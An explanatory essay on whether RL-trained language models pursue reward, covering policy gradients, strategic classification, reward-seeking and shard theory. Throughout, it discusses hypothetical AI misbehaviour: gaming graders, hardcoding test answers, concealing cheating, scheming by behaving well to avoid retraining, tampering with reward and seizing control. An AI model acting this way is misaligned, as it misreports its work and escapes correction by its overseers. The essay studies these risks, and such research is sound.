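# Whether a trained policy's objective is the reward it was trained on

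## What are reward, a policy and a strategic classification game?

In reinforcement learning, a computer system produces outputs, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring outputs become more common. AI companies use this method to turn language models, which start out as predictors of text, into assistants and programmers. Some researchers think the trained system pursues the score. Others think it has only acquired habits and values that earned high scores during training, and that the score itself plays no part in how it chooses.

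The disagreement matters to anyone who designs the scoring. Strategic classification is a theory from computer science about people who adjust themselves to do well under a published rule. It assumes that whoever faces the rule wants a high score, so applying it to AI systems means assuming that they want one too.

### The policy-gradient update

A policy is the trained system's rule for choosing outputs given inputs. For a language model, the policy is the network with its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. Given a prompt, the network assigns a probability to every possible reply, and the software samples one. Reward is the number that training assigns to that reply and uses to update the policy. The grader is whatever produces this number, such as a set of unit tests (small programs that check whether code works) or a second network that predicts which of two answers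 people would prefer.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the update rule from which much of the current practice descends. He named it REINFORCE. After each output, every weight w changes by

Δw = α (r − b) e

Here α is the learning rate, a small positive number that scales the step, r is the reward, and b is a baseline, often a running average of past rewards. The last term, e, is the derivative of the logarithm of the output's probability with respect to the weight w. It gives the direction in which to change w to make that output more likely. The further the reward is above the baseline, the larger the change in that direction, and a reward below the baseline reverses the change.

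A policy with one weight and two possible outputs is small enough to work by hand. Suppose that the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and that the policy can answer "Canberra" (y = 1) or "Sydney" (y = 0). It answers "Canberra" with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−wx))

where the e is now the ordinary constant 2.718… and x is the input, which can be 1 for this prompt. Williams shows that for a unit of this type, with the baseline at zero, the rule becomes

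Δw = α r (y − p) x

In this example, α = 0.5 and the weight w starts at 0, so p = 0.5. The grader gives 1 for "Canberra" and 0 for "Sydney". If the draw is "Canberra", the weight rises by 0.5 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.25, and the probability of "Canberra" on the next try goes from 0.5 to about 0.56. If the draw is "Sydney", the reward is zero and the weight doesn't change. Each draw is equally likely, so the average change in the weight is 0.125.

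Williams proved that, with a constant learning rate, the average update equals α times the slope of expected reward. In this example the expected reward is p and its slope at the starting point is p(1 − p) = 0.25, so with α = 0.5 the average update is 0.125. A baseline of 0.5 leaves this average unchanged and removes the noise, because both answers now raise the weight by 0.125. "Sydney" raises it because its reward is below the baseline, so the update makes "Sydney" less likely and "Canberra" more likely.

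The formula for p contains the weight and the input, but not the reward r. The reward comes after the output and affects the policy only by changing the weight. If someone removed the grader after that first step, the policy would still answer "Canberra" about 56% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, gives a more everyday example of a thermostat that earns +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. Its policy takes in the temperature and switches the heater on or off. The +1 shapes that policy but is neither an input to it nor an output from it.

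A policy need not take reward as an input, but some do. A decision transformer, for example, takes a desired total reward as part of its input. An ordinary policy can also get information about a grader from a prompt that mentions the tests, and weights that reward has shaped might come to encode something about reward. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward shapes patterns of computation in a network, and that we shouldn't expect the network to want reward as a result.

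Williams writes that the learning system's objective is to search for the weights that maximize expected reward, which is true of the search. But textbooks, including Lambert's, also describe an agent whose goal is to maximize reward, and this wording makes it easy to mistake the search's objective for the objective of the policy it finds.

### How a language model comes to be trained on reward

Unlike the thermostat, which starts from nothing, a language model is first pretrained. An algorithm adjusts the network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. Its predictions are graded only against the text itself, and the result is a model that continues documents. Lambert prompts Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor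 of Florida, some news about social services and a note that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, answers the same prompt in two tidy sentences.

Much of that difference comes from instruction tuning, in which the network learns to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning follows. The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, the grader scores them, the algorithm updates the weights, and the cycle repeats, often for thousands of batches. The mathematics is still that of 1992. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) writes the gradient for a prompt x and a response y as

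∇J(θ) = E[ R(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) ]

where θ stands for all the weights, J for the expected reward, π(y | x) for the probability that the policy gives to the response, and E for an average over prompts and sampled responses. The derivation is short. For one prompt, the expected reward is the sum, over every possible response, of its probability times its reward. Only the probabilities depend on the weights, so only they need differentiating, and the derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm. The sum then turns back into an average, which the algorithm can estimate from samples.

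The algorithm never differentiates the grader. It uses only the number the grader outputs, so a pass or fail from a test suite works as well as a verdict from a neural network.

A popular current version, group relative policy optimization, has the policy write several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Every token in an answer then gets the same credit. If a long chain of reasoning ends in a correct result, the update favours both the step that solved the problem and any irrelevant remarks in the chain.

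Reinforcement learning has become a larger part of training. According to Lambert, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, whose recipe ChatGPT followed, with reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts, using a grader trained on human comparisons. Tülu 3's training added a small final run on about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek R1's training centred on such runs, which continued until performance levelled off. In 2026, several developers train separate specialist models with extensive reinforcement learning and then merge them into one; the Chinese company Moonshot merged nine to make Kimi K3. Many recipes penalize the policy for drifting too far from its starting point, though developers of reasoning models often drop the penalty.

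So the policy has already been trained on a lot of writing about exams, grades and people who chase them before a grader scores its outputs, though it may or may not use any of this.

### The leader and the follower

Strategic classification is a game in which a leader publishes a scoring rule and followers change what they display, at a cost, to score well. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues model it in *Strategic Classification* (2015) as a Stackelberg game, in which the first player commits to a move and the second responds. They call the leader Jury and the follower Contestant.

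The leader moves first and publishes a classifier f, which takes a follower's features and returns 1 for accept or 0 for reject. (Hardt and colleagues use 1 and −1, which changes only the arithmetic.) The follower has true features x, knows the rule, and picks new features x′ to maximize

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where c(x, x′) is the cost of moving from x to x′. The choice that achieves this maximum is the follower's best response. The leader then applies f to the altered features, and succeeds if the verdict matches the right verdict on the *original* ones.

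Their example is school admissions. Studies had found that children do better at school when their parents own more books, so an admissions office might count the books. Parents who learn of this can buy books that nobody reads.

Suppose, for example, that the school wants to admit families who own at least 100 books, that admission is worth 1 to any family, and that each extra book costs 0.02. If the school publishes a cutoff of 100, a family with 51 books buys 49 more for 0.98 and comes out slightly ahead. A family with 50 books would have to pay 1 to gain 1, so it doesn't buy any. The cutoff therefore admits every family that started with 51 or more books. If the school, as leader, foresees this, it publishes a cutoff of 149 instead. A family with 100 books then buys the 49 it needs, but a family with 99 would need 50 and doesn't buy them, so the school admits exactly the families it wants.

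The drawback is that a deserving family with 100 books must buy 49 it has no use for. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average cost to qualified people of being accepted the social burden. They prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, a leader who adopts a more accurate rule than the best one that ignores gaming must also increase that burden.

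How well the leader can do depends on the follower's costs. When each state has a fixed cost wherever the follower started, as with books, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that learns a nearly optimal rule from labelled examples. They show that for general costs, finding even an approximately optimal rule is computationally intractable. They also tested the method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a deliberately approximate cost function. The method beat a standard classifier even when the spammers gamed only a little.

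### Gaming and improvement

In that version of the game, every response by the follower is a nuisance, since the leader's success depends on the original features. This fits the attic example but not a pupil who hears about an entrance exam and learns algebra. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) distinguishes gaming from improvement with everyday examples. A student who switches schools for a better class rank is gaming, while one who studies more becomes a better candidate. Opening more credit cards may raise a credit score without making anyone more likely to repay a loan.

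Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, formalise the distinction between gaming and improvement. Gaming changes the verdict but not the true quality, while improvement changes both. Which one a rule encourages depends on what causes what, and that can be hard to see. Suppose a software company favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. This rule encourages improvement if contributing makes people better engineers, but gaming if good engineers merely tend to contribute. Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that produce improvement is in general as hard as working out the causal structure.

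The effort each action takes also matters. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) gives a classroom example in which a teacher sees a test score and a homework score. A student can study, which raises both scores, cheat on the test, or copy the homework. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each score, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test only, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework only. If only the test counts, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the grade and an hour of study adds 2, so cheating is more effective. If each score counts for half, study adds 2 points and cheating or copying adds 1.5, so a student who cares only about the grade will study.

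But if cheating and copying each yield 5 points an hour, no weighting of the scores will get the student to study. An hour split evenly between them adds 2.5 points to each score, which is more than an hour of studying adds, so the student earns more credit by cheating and copying however the teacher weights the scores. Kleinberg and Raghavan show more generally that a rule that rewards higher scores can bring about the desired effort only if the student cannot score better by spending that effort another way. Where such a rule exists, a weighted sum of the scores is enough.

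### What the follower wants

The student in this model "wants to score well", as Kleinberg and Raghavan put it, and acts rationally and optimally to do so. Podimata finds that the vast majority of the literature likewise assumes followers best-respond, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still describes a Contestant who always best-responds.

Critics have mostly questioned the follower's skill and knowledge. Milli and colleagues concede that real people are unlikely to play exact best responses, and the main results of Miller and colleagues need only approximate ones. Goldner (2023), in *Machine Learning and Incentives*, objects that applicants rarely know the exact rule. None of these criticisms questions whether the follower wants a favorable decision, and there is little reason to doubt this when the follower is human. Parents, for example, want the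 school place before the school publishes anything. Goldner attributes the whole problem to the data belonging to individuals who want to affect the decisions made about them.

A trained policy fits the follower's role well in other respects. A developer sets up a grader, the policy produces an output, and the grader scores the output's visible features, which may not reflect its real quality. Arguably, the training process fits the role better, since it does adjust weights towards higher scores. The policy has no wish that predates its training, only what pretraining and many later updates have left in its weights. That might be a general pursuit of high scores, which would carry over to a new rule as soon as the policy had information about it. It might equally be a collection of habits that scored well under the old rule and would persist under the new one until further training changed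 them. The game requires a follower that wants a high score, so the policy fully fits the role only if training on reward has given it that aim.

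## What would it mean for reward to be a policy's objective?

Someone who says that reward is a policy's objective could mean any of five things:

1. The training algorithm searches for weights that maximize expected reward.
2. In the situations that training covers, the policy behaves as if it were maximizing reward.
3. The policy prefers reward to the task when it can't have both.
4. The policy represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.
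5. The policy values reward for its own sake.

It is easy to slide from one of these to another.

### What the algorithm seeks and what the policy does

Williams's proof that the average update follows the slope of expected reward supports the claim that the algorithm is a reward-maximizing search, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy gets much reward. Suppose pretraining had left the policy from the Canberra example with a one-in-a-million chance of giving the right answer. With a baseline of zero, answering "Sydney" gets no reward and causes no update, so the weight stays where it is until the policy happens to answer "Canberra", which takes a million tries on average. The algorithm is a reward-maximizing search throughout, even though the policy gets almost no reward. We also can't infer anything about the algorithm from what a policy wants, since a policy could in principle come to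 want high scores from its pretraining text, before any reinforcement learning.

The glossary of *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) defines three kinds of objective. The base objective is what the training process optimizes. The behavioral objective is what the trained system appears to optimize, or more formally, what a perfect method of inferring goals from behaviour would recover. The mesa-objective is the trained system's own objective, which it has only if it is itself an optimizer. A policy made up entirely of habits therefore has no mesa-objective, even if its behaviour looks purposeful.

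A policy can also behave perfectly in training without having reward as its objective. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives the example of a policy that is rewarded for collecting gold coins. If coins are the only round gold things in training, a policy with the goal "get round gold things" can earn as much reward as a policy with any other goal. Such a policy would pick up a gold medal that earned no reward, and it would have no reason to press a button that raised its reward without giving it any coins.

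### Choosing reward over the task

Turner calls a policy that would press the button a "reward optimizer", and *reward-maximizer* means the same thing. Such a policy gets a lot of reward, and when it can have either reward or the completed task but not both, it reliably chooses reward. His example is a person having pizza with friends. Eating the pizza releases reward in the brain, and a reward optimizer who had to choose between the pizza and that reward would take the reward.

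Turner also thinks most people would take the pleasure without the pizza unless they were really hungry, which makes the example less clear-cut. But he doesn't think pleasure and the brain's reward signal are the same thing. One choice about pizza also wouldn't make anyone a reward optimizer, since the definition requires the same preference across many such choices.

The definition covers only what a policy chooses, so a policy could meet it without containing any representation of reward. OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and the agent learned to circle endlessly and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) uses the boat as an example of earning high reward with no awareness of a grader. But the agent has probably learned only to circle, and if the designers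 moved all the points to the finish line, it would presumably keep circling until further training changed it.

A policy with no concept of a grader could maximize reward everywhere only if it had something like an enormous table listing the highest-reward action for every situation in which doing the task doesn't maximize reward. No training run could fill in that table for situations that have never come up. So if a policy reliably chooses reward over the task in unfamiliar situations, it probably represents something about how it gets reward.

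### Acting on beliefs about the grader

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research use "reward-seeking" to mean how far a model has some representation of its grader and adjusts what it does to suit its beliefs about what that grader will reward. They measure it as causal sensitivity, which is how much changing those beliefs changes the behaviour. If a model writes for-loops in 80% of its programs when it believes the grader likes them, and in 30% when it believes the grader dislikes them, its sensitivity on those programs is 50 percentage points. The boat's sensitivity is zero because it has no beliefs about a grader to change.

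The grader in this definition can be a reward model in training, an evaluator in a test or a monitor of the deployed system. Working out the grader's criteria doesn't make a policy a reward-seeker unless the policy also acts on those beliefs, though it need not mention them in its written reasoning.

However, a policy that only wants to please its users might also switch to for-loops on learning that the grader likes them, because it takes the grader's preference as evidence of theirs. Højmark and colleagues therefore lead the model to believe that the grader and the users or developers want different things, and test whom it follows.

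A reward-seeker need not be a reward-maximizer. For example, a policy might use whichever quotation marks it thinks the grader prefers but still refuse to break a promise for a higher score. A reward-seeker may also score poorly, since its beliefs about the grader may be wrong.

A model can also be a reward-seeker on some inputs but not others. In ordinary chat it might rely on habits that tend to satisfy users, while on coding tasks that resemble its training it might reason about the grader. Coding environments often contain clear signs of what the grader checks, such as unit tests, so training in them is especially likely to reinforce attention to the grader. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a specified range of inputs, and a result about code may not apply to conversation.

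### Reasons for wanting a good score

Carlsmith compares two employees. One values good performance reviews for their own sake, like a terminal reward-seeker. The other wants good reviews in order to get a raise and eventually buy a nicer house, like an instrumental reward-seeker.

Both employees count as reward-seekers under Højmark and colleagues' definition. If they learn that reviewers have started to care about punctuality, both will turn up on time, so changing their beliefs about the reviewers can't tell them apart. That would require changing their beliefs about what a good review leads to. If the company announced that reviews no longer affected pay, the employee who wanted the house would lose interest in them.

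An AI could have peculiar instrumental reasons for seeking reward. Carlsmith imagines a policy that seeks it so that its designers will get raises. He is most concerned about policies that seek reward now to gain power later, which he calls schemers. He borrows the example of a robot that wants to go to location B while its developers are training it to go to location A. If it goes to B, training will change what it wants, so it goes to A until training ends and then heads for B. Carlsmith is unsure that this would work, because training keeps adjusting the robot's weights even while it behaves well, so its goal might drift anyway.

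Reward-seekers can also differ in how far ahead they look. Carlsmith defines an episode, roughly, as the span of time containing the consequences that training penalizes a policy for ignoring. An on-episode reward-seeker wants reward only within that span. A beyond-episode reward-seeker also wants reward in later episodes, or for other copies of the same model. Carlsmith complains that people too quickly assume that a policy that wants the reward training pushes it towards will also want to maximize reward over all time.

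A conversation can contain more than one episode. Suppose a developer has a policy write some code and then, for a separate reward, confess to any cheating. The confession is its own episode. If confessing is rewarded, an on-episode reward-seeker will confess, because the reward for the code belongs to an earlier episode. A beyond-episode reward-seeker might keep quiet so that the developer doesn't close the loophole.

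### Wanting something close to reward

*Fitness-Seekers*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, extends the category to policies that want something close to reward. Training and testing give some patterns of behaviour more influence over the system that people end up using. A fitness-seeker wants that influence, or something that leads almost directly to it, such as reward, while a schemer wants influence as a means to a further goal.

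One kind of fitness-seeker cares only about the action it is taking now. In basic policy-gradient training, the algorithm reinforces each action in proportion to its return, the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Take an episode with three actions, where the rewards are 5, 0 and 2 and γ is 1. The return is 7 for the first action and 2 for the third. Suppose a trick at the third step would raise the last reward to 3 but lead the grader to take back the earlier 5. A policy whose objective is the return on each action would use the trick, while a policy whose objective is the total reward wouldn't. Language models usually get a single reward at the end, so every action has the same return and the two policies behave identically.

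Another kind, the deployment influence seeker, wants to be the system people use and will give up reward for that. Redwood describes an "honest test" in which developers truthfully offer a system full control of its own training inside an isolated container. An on-episode reward-seeker that believed the offer would set its reward to the maximum. A deployment influence seeker would not, because developers who saw it do so might not deploy it.

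Redwood Research does not count habits such as hardcoding the answers to faulty tests as having reward as an objective. These habits may earn reward, but a policy can have them even if its objective is not reward or anything close to it.

### Habits and values tied to contexts

The rival view is that training mostly produces learned heuristics, such as the circling boat's. These are dispositions that training reinforced because they earned reward in certain situations, and that now operate without reference to reward.

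Quintin Pope and Turner developed a fuller version of this view, called shard theory, and applied it first to people. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from CHAI, where Turner was then a postdoc, summarizes it. When someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre activates and strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to hang out or tell a joke. The result is a shard, an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts. The *shard theory* entry on the forum LessWrong extends the idea to artificial networks, where a shard that brings reinforcement becomes more likely to activate again in similar contexts.

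Some shards may be little more than reflexes, but others can draw on everything the network has learned. Pope and Turner describe a baby that gets reward from the taste of sugar and so develops a shard for juice. Although reward created this shard, it steers the baby towards juice rather than reward, and it can influence the baby's plans for getting juice.

Shard theory began without a precise definition of a shard or a procedure for finding one in a network, which makes it hard to refute. It also allows for a shard that values high scores. Turner expects intelligent agents to have some values concerning reward, though weaker than their main ones. A model that thought about users in chat and about graders when writing code would fit shard theory quite well and would also be a reward-seeker on code. So the two views disagree largely about how widely a policy cares about reward and how much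 that outweighs everything else it cares about.

### Four policies that get full marks

Four policies trained on algebra exams could all get full marks for different reasons. The first solves any equation it meets out of habit. The second is like a student who loves algebra, the third is like a student who wants only the grade, and the fourth does well only to avoid being retrained. All four behave as if they were maximizing marks, and their behavior differs only when something changes. The table gives each policy's likely response to three changes, assuming no further training.

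| Policy | Someone offers full marks without the work | The next exam will be on geometry | Marks will no longer have any consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit of solving equations | Solves the equations anyway | Keeps solving equations | Keeps solving equations |
| Student who loves algebra | Does the algebra | Keeps studying algebra | Keeps studying algebra |
| Student who wants the grade | Takes the marks | Studies geometry | Still tries for full marks |
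| Agent that avoids retraining | Takes them if this won't lead to retraining | Studies geometry | Stops trying for marks |

The policy with the habit and the student who loves algebra are neither reward-maximizers nor reward-seekers. The love of algebra is also a learned heuristic if good marks produced it, even though the student may plan a career around it. Carlsmith would call this student a training saint, his term for a policy that pursues the thing its trainers reward. The student might change course by taking the new exam as a sign that geometry is more worth knowing.

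The student who wants the grade fits the last four of the five claims. Most real students want grades for what they lead to, so they would study geometry, but might well stop trying if the grades had no consequences.

The agent that avoids retraining is a reward-seeker as long as its marks can affect whether anyone retrains it. It isn't reliably a reward-maximizer, because it will turn down free marks if accepting them might get it caught and retrained. If its only goal is to remain in use, it is also a fitness-seeker. If it is waiting for a chance to gain power, it is a schemer.

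### What the follower needs

A policy can be the follower in a strategic classification game only if it responds to the rule. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The ground is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it goes right and 0.3 if it goes left.

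If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1, the two figures swap. A mouse that knows about the move will go left, while a mouse that goes right out of habit will find the cheese only 30% of the time. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt in this way if their actions had different effects. An observer can run the test without knowing why the mouse wants cheese.

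The follower's motives also don't matter in the original game, where its response depends only on the gain and the cost. In an experiment with spam reviews, Hardt and colleagues reasoned that removing a link to malware has a high cost for a spammer, because the message then loses its purpose. This spammer counts as a follower even though it doesn't value the classifier's approval for its own sake.

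The difference between terminal and instrumental seeking can go into the follower's payoff as a number v, the value of a good score:

v f(x′) − c(x, x′)

For a terminal reward-seeker, v stays the same whatever the score leads to. For the agent that avoids retraining, v falls to zero once retraining is impossible, and the agent then stops responding. Both are followers until then, so the model doesn't require the policy to value reward for its own sake.

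It does require the policy to act on its beliefs about the grader, at least if the policy is to respond without further training. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) makes the role of belief explicit by letting the follower respond to its own estimate of the rule. Leaders who assume that this estimate matches the real rule can make mistakes even when the two are similar. A policy's estimate of the grader might come from training, a prompt or a mistaken guess.

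The follower doesn't have to be a reward-maximizer, because its objective can include other values. Suppose a policy's objective assigns 1 to a good score, −0.01 to changing its quotation marks, and −5 to breaking a promise. Its best response is to change the quotation marks and keep the promise, even if breaking it would earn a good score. But if these values can be anything, then even the policy with the habit is a follower, one for which no good score outweighs the negative value of a change, and the model predicts nothing. The model is useful only if someone can estimate these values before seeing the response.

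Valuing reward for its own sake isn't enough to make a policy a follower either. Carlsmith describes a policy that, after training in 2023, values the score the 2023 grader would give. It keeps pursuing that score in 2024, even if a new rule is published. He thinks policies are more likely to value the score from whichever grader is evaluating them, since training under the 2024 grader would penalize pursuing the old grader's score.

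## Does selecting for reward produce a policy that wants reward?

Reinforcement learning nudges a policy's weights towards higher reward thousands of times, so many people expect the resulting policy to want reward. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook encourages this expectation by defining reinforcement learning as learning how to act to maximize a numerical reward signal. Turner did his PhD on the theory of reinforcement learning and says even he believed it.

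The argument that training produces a reward-maximizer has three steps. First, training selects for reward. Second, enough selection produces a policy that gets as much reward as possible. Third, such a policy will choose reward over the task whenever it can't have both, so it is a reward-maximizer. The first step is true of the algorithm by construction, but the argument's problems begin with the second.

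### What the convergence theorems prove

Some algorithms do come with a proof that they reach the best possible policy. One of them, value iteration, keeps a table of every state the agent could be in, with an estimate of the discounted reward it can collect from there. It recalculates each estimate from the neighbouring ones, over and over:

V(s) = max [ r + γV(s′) ]

The maximum is over the available actions, r is the reward for an action, s′ is the state the action leads to, and γ is the discount factor.

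A hypothetical robot gets a reward of 1 per step for putting away trash in a kitchen. A corridor leads to another room with a button, and pressing the button gives a reward of 10 per step. Walking gives no reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. All value estimates start at zero. After the first round of updates, the estimates are 1 for the kitchen, 0 for the corridor and 10 for the button room. After the second, they are 1.9, 9 and 19. In the third round, staying in the kitchen is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71 and leaving for the corridor is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the robot should now leave. Eventually, heading for the button from the kitchen is worth 81, compared with 10 for cleaning forever.

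*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that an agent seeking to maximize reward may have an incentive to rewrite the program that computes that reward. Humans can see how such exploits lead to reward, so an advanced system designed to maximize reward presumably could too. But this argument describes what a reward-maximizer would do once it existed, and doesn't show whether training produces one.

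Turner objects that the proofs depend on conditions that don't hold in the real world. Value iteration requires a model of where every action leads. Algorithms that learn from experience have to keep trying every action in every state, and a robot that did this in a real building would soon destroy itself. He gives the example of an extremely rewarding drug on the far side of the world. Value iteration would spread the reward back, state by state, until the agent set off to get the drug. Human brains also learn from reward, but most people never travel to get such a drug.

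Policy-gradient training also depends on exploration, as the policy with a one-in-a-million chance of answering "Canberra" showed. Suppose the robot chooses between the button and the trash by that policy's formula, and picks the button with probability p. If the button earns d more than the trash, the average update towards the button is

α p(1 − p) d

At p = 0.000001 this is about 250,000 times smaller than at p = 0.5, however large d is.

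Exploration isn't the only obstacle. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that trained models systematically miss their stated objective because of errors of approximation, estimation and optimization. Roughly, the network may be unable to represent the best policy, the data may misrepresent the objective, and training may not find the best weights. However, a policy that falls short of the maximum may still be trying to reach it.

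Some algorithms can overcome the exploration problem. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen points out that an algorithm with a learned model of the world can train a policy on experience simulated by that model. The robot could then learn to head for the button without ever leaving the kitchen. This doesn't help much with language models, because their usual training reinforces only answers that the policy actually wrote.

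### Everything that comes with reward

The case for reward-maximization doesn't strictly need the theorems. Training favours policies that get more reward, so perhaps it ends with policies that want reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with reward, like the roundness of Carlsmith's gold coins or, in Turner's own example, the colour of a goal that is the only red object around. One of the hosts of Hear This Idea compares this to breeding dogs. If someone keeps breeding from the best performer in each litter, the later dogs may be excellent at the task without knowing anything about the selection.

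Turner's main counterexample is evolution, which selected our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how well they spread their genes, including through relatives. Yet most people don't try to maximize their fitness, and many have never heard of it. The inference from "training selects for X" to "training produces something that wants X" is therefore invalid, though its conclusion may still be true in a particular case.

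Cohen told Hear This Idea that evolution is a slow and rather dumb optimizer that is still shaping humans. Sperm banks offer men an easy way to have many more children, but they haven't existed long enough to shape human desires. Evolution can select for a desire only through its effect on how many offspring real people have. A reinforcement learning algorithm with a good model of the world could test policies in an imagined world with sperm banks and discard any policy that ignored the sperm banks.

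This is a good reason to expect AI training to get closer to its target than evolution did, but it also implies that selection isn't enough by itself. Selection can separate policies that want reward from policies that want red objects only in situations, real or imagined, where a policy can have one without the other. The result therefore depends heavily on how often training includes such situations.

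The essayist Gwern points out that evolution doesn't plan or model anything, but it produced people who deliberately try to win at Go. By analogy, a training algorithm that has no representation of reward might still produce a policy that has one.

Other critics of Turner argue that selection also happens among algorithms. Researchers try many algorithms and keep the ones whose policies earn high reward across many tasks, so even if today's methods don't produce reward-maximizers, researchers may be searching for one that does. One critic predicted that Dreamer, a very general method, would produce a policy that looked more like a reward-maximizer in a cheese-finding maze than the policy produced by the simpler method in earlier experiments.

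This adds to the pressure for high reward, but Turner's reply applies here too. A method that produces policies whose objective is cheese will do as well on the benchmark as one that produces policies whose objective is reward, unless some of the mazes offer reward without cheese. Researchers also want methods that need little compute and work across different domains. If they also select for policies that quickly find out what earns reward in an unfamiliar domain, that selection is more likely to produce reward-seeking, and Cohen's argument depends on it.

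### Which thoughts training reinforces

Turner argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a can. When the reward arrives, the robot's network is probably representing the trash, the can and the movement of its arm, so the update strengthens computations about trash.

Later the robot learns that the button changes its weights. It could press the button itself, but Turner asks why it would. Pressing would make it more likely to press again, and nothing in its training has given it a reason to want that. He suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" sounds like something any agent would enjoy.

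Turner argued in 2022 that the robot would not necessarily come to want reward even if training strengthened an early thought such as "if I put this away, I'll get rewarded". A robot working in a blue room could equally have thought "if I put this away, the wall will be blue", but nobody expects it to end up caring about blue walls.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the reward depends on what the robot does and the wall's color doesn't. Reward also follows success in every room, and Turner accepts that training on a broad range of tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward more than thoughts about any one task. He has also corrected his original claim that reward only strengthens existing computations. Updates can build new ones, though he thinks they do so more easily by extending old ones. For instance, an agent that already runs from wolves might learn to run from large furry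 animals after a bear frightens it. So a robot might develop thoughts about reward during training, but probably after it had developed thoughts about trash.

Turner's other evidence is that people learn from reward in the brain but mostly come to care about things such as friends and dogs. Cohen objects that people aren't pure reinforcement learners, because many of our desires are innate, such as the attraction teenagers feel before they have any romantic experience to learn from. If genes supply many of our goals directly, the fact that we don't chase dopamine is little evidence about a system whose goals all come from reward. Turner's defenders point out that shard theory does include innate reward circuits and learning by prediction. But a circuit that rewards an experience is different from an innate desire for it, so human psychology remains fairly weak evidence for either side.

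### When another motive costs reward

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) describes training that separates reward from the things that usually come with it. An imaginary company, Magma, uses human feedback to train a model, Alex, on a very wide range of tasks. Cotra assumes the training works, so Alex becomes a creative planner that understands how people score it, including the mistakes they make. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, for example, Alex would have earned more reward by not saying that the Earth orbits the Sun.

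In such cases honesty earns less reward than what Cotra calls playing the training game, in which Alex makes its behaviour look as desirable as possible to the people scoring it, even when this goes against what they intended. If Alex had a motive that made it play less ruthlessly, it would lose reward, and training would give it a constant incentive to drop the motive, or at least to stop acting on it.

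Some people have told Cotra that honesty might be an especially simple or natural strategy for a network to learn, so training might settle on it even if it earned slightly less reward. She thinks it is dangerous to bet that training will be powerful enough to produce a transformative model but too weak to find a strategy that predictably earns more reward.

The formula for the average update suggests an answer somewhere in between. As long as dishonest answers get more reward, training never quite stops pushing the policy towards them, but the push is tiny if the policy almost never gives one. Our robot might never find the button, but a model trained on much of the internet can already flatter people and will probably do it occasionally, so training can reinforce it.

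Even so, training favours behaviour that earns reward, whatever the motive behind it. Alex might want to help people, and play the training game because this lets it keep that goal. Cotra accepts this, but notes that many other goals would have led to the same behaviour and the same reward. She finds it very plausible that Alex would end up with a complicated set of motives other than reward, as humans did under evolution. And if Magma somehow removed every situation in which dishonesty earned more reward, the two strategies would earn the same amount, and reward alone wouldn't determine which one Alex learned.

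Cotra's argument gives some reason to expect capable policies to be reward-seekers, since Alex acts on its beliefs about its graders whatever it ultimately wants. It gives much less reason to expect them to value reward for its own sake. Cotra's main worry doesn't depend on the difference, because she thinks Alex would eventually try to seize control with either motive.

### Would an agent with other values avoid the button?

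Turner thinks a capable agent would protect the values it already has. Suppose the robot wants clean rooms and understands that pressing the button would gradually make it want to press buttons. It would then clean fewer rooms, so it leaves the button alone. Turner thinks people usually avoid hard drugs for a similar reason. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do, as one would keep cocaine away from a baby.

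This could work for a single, conspicuous button. If the robot never presses it, training never reinforces pressing. It works less well in Cotra's cases, where a model can earn a little extra reward by shading the truth in thousands of ordinary answers. A model that wants to stay honest would have to notice and resist every such case, because training would reinforce any lapse.

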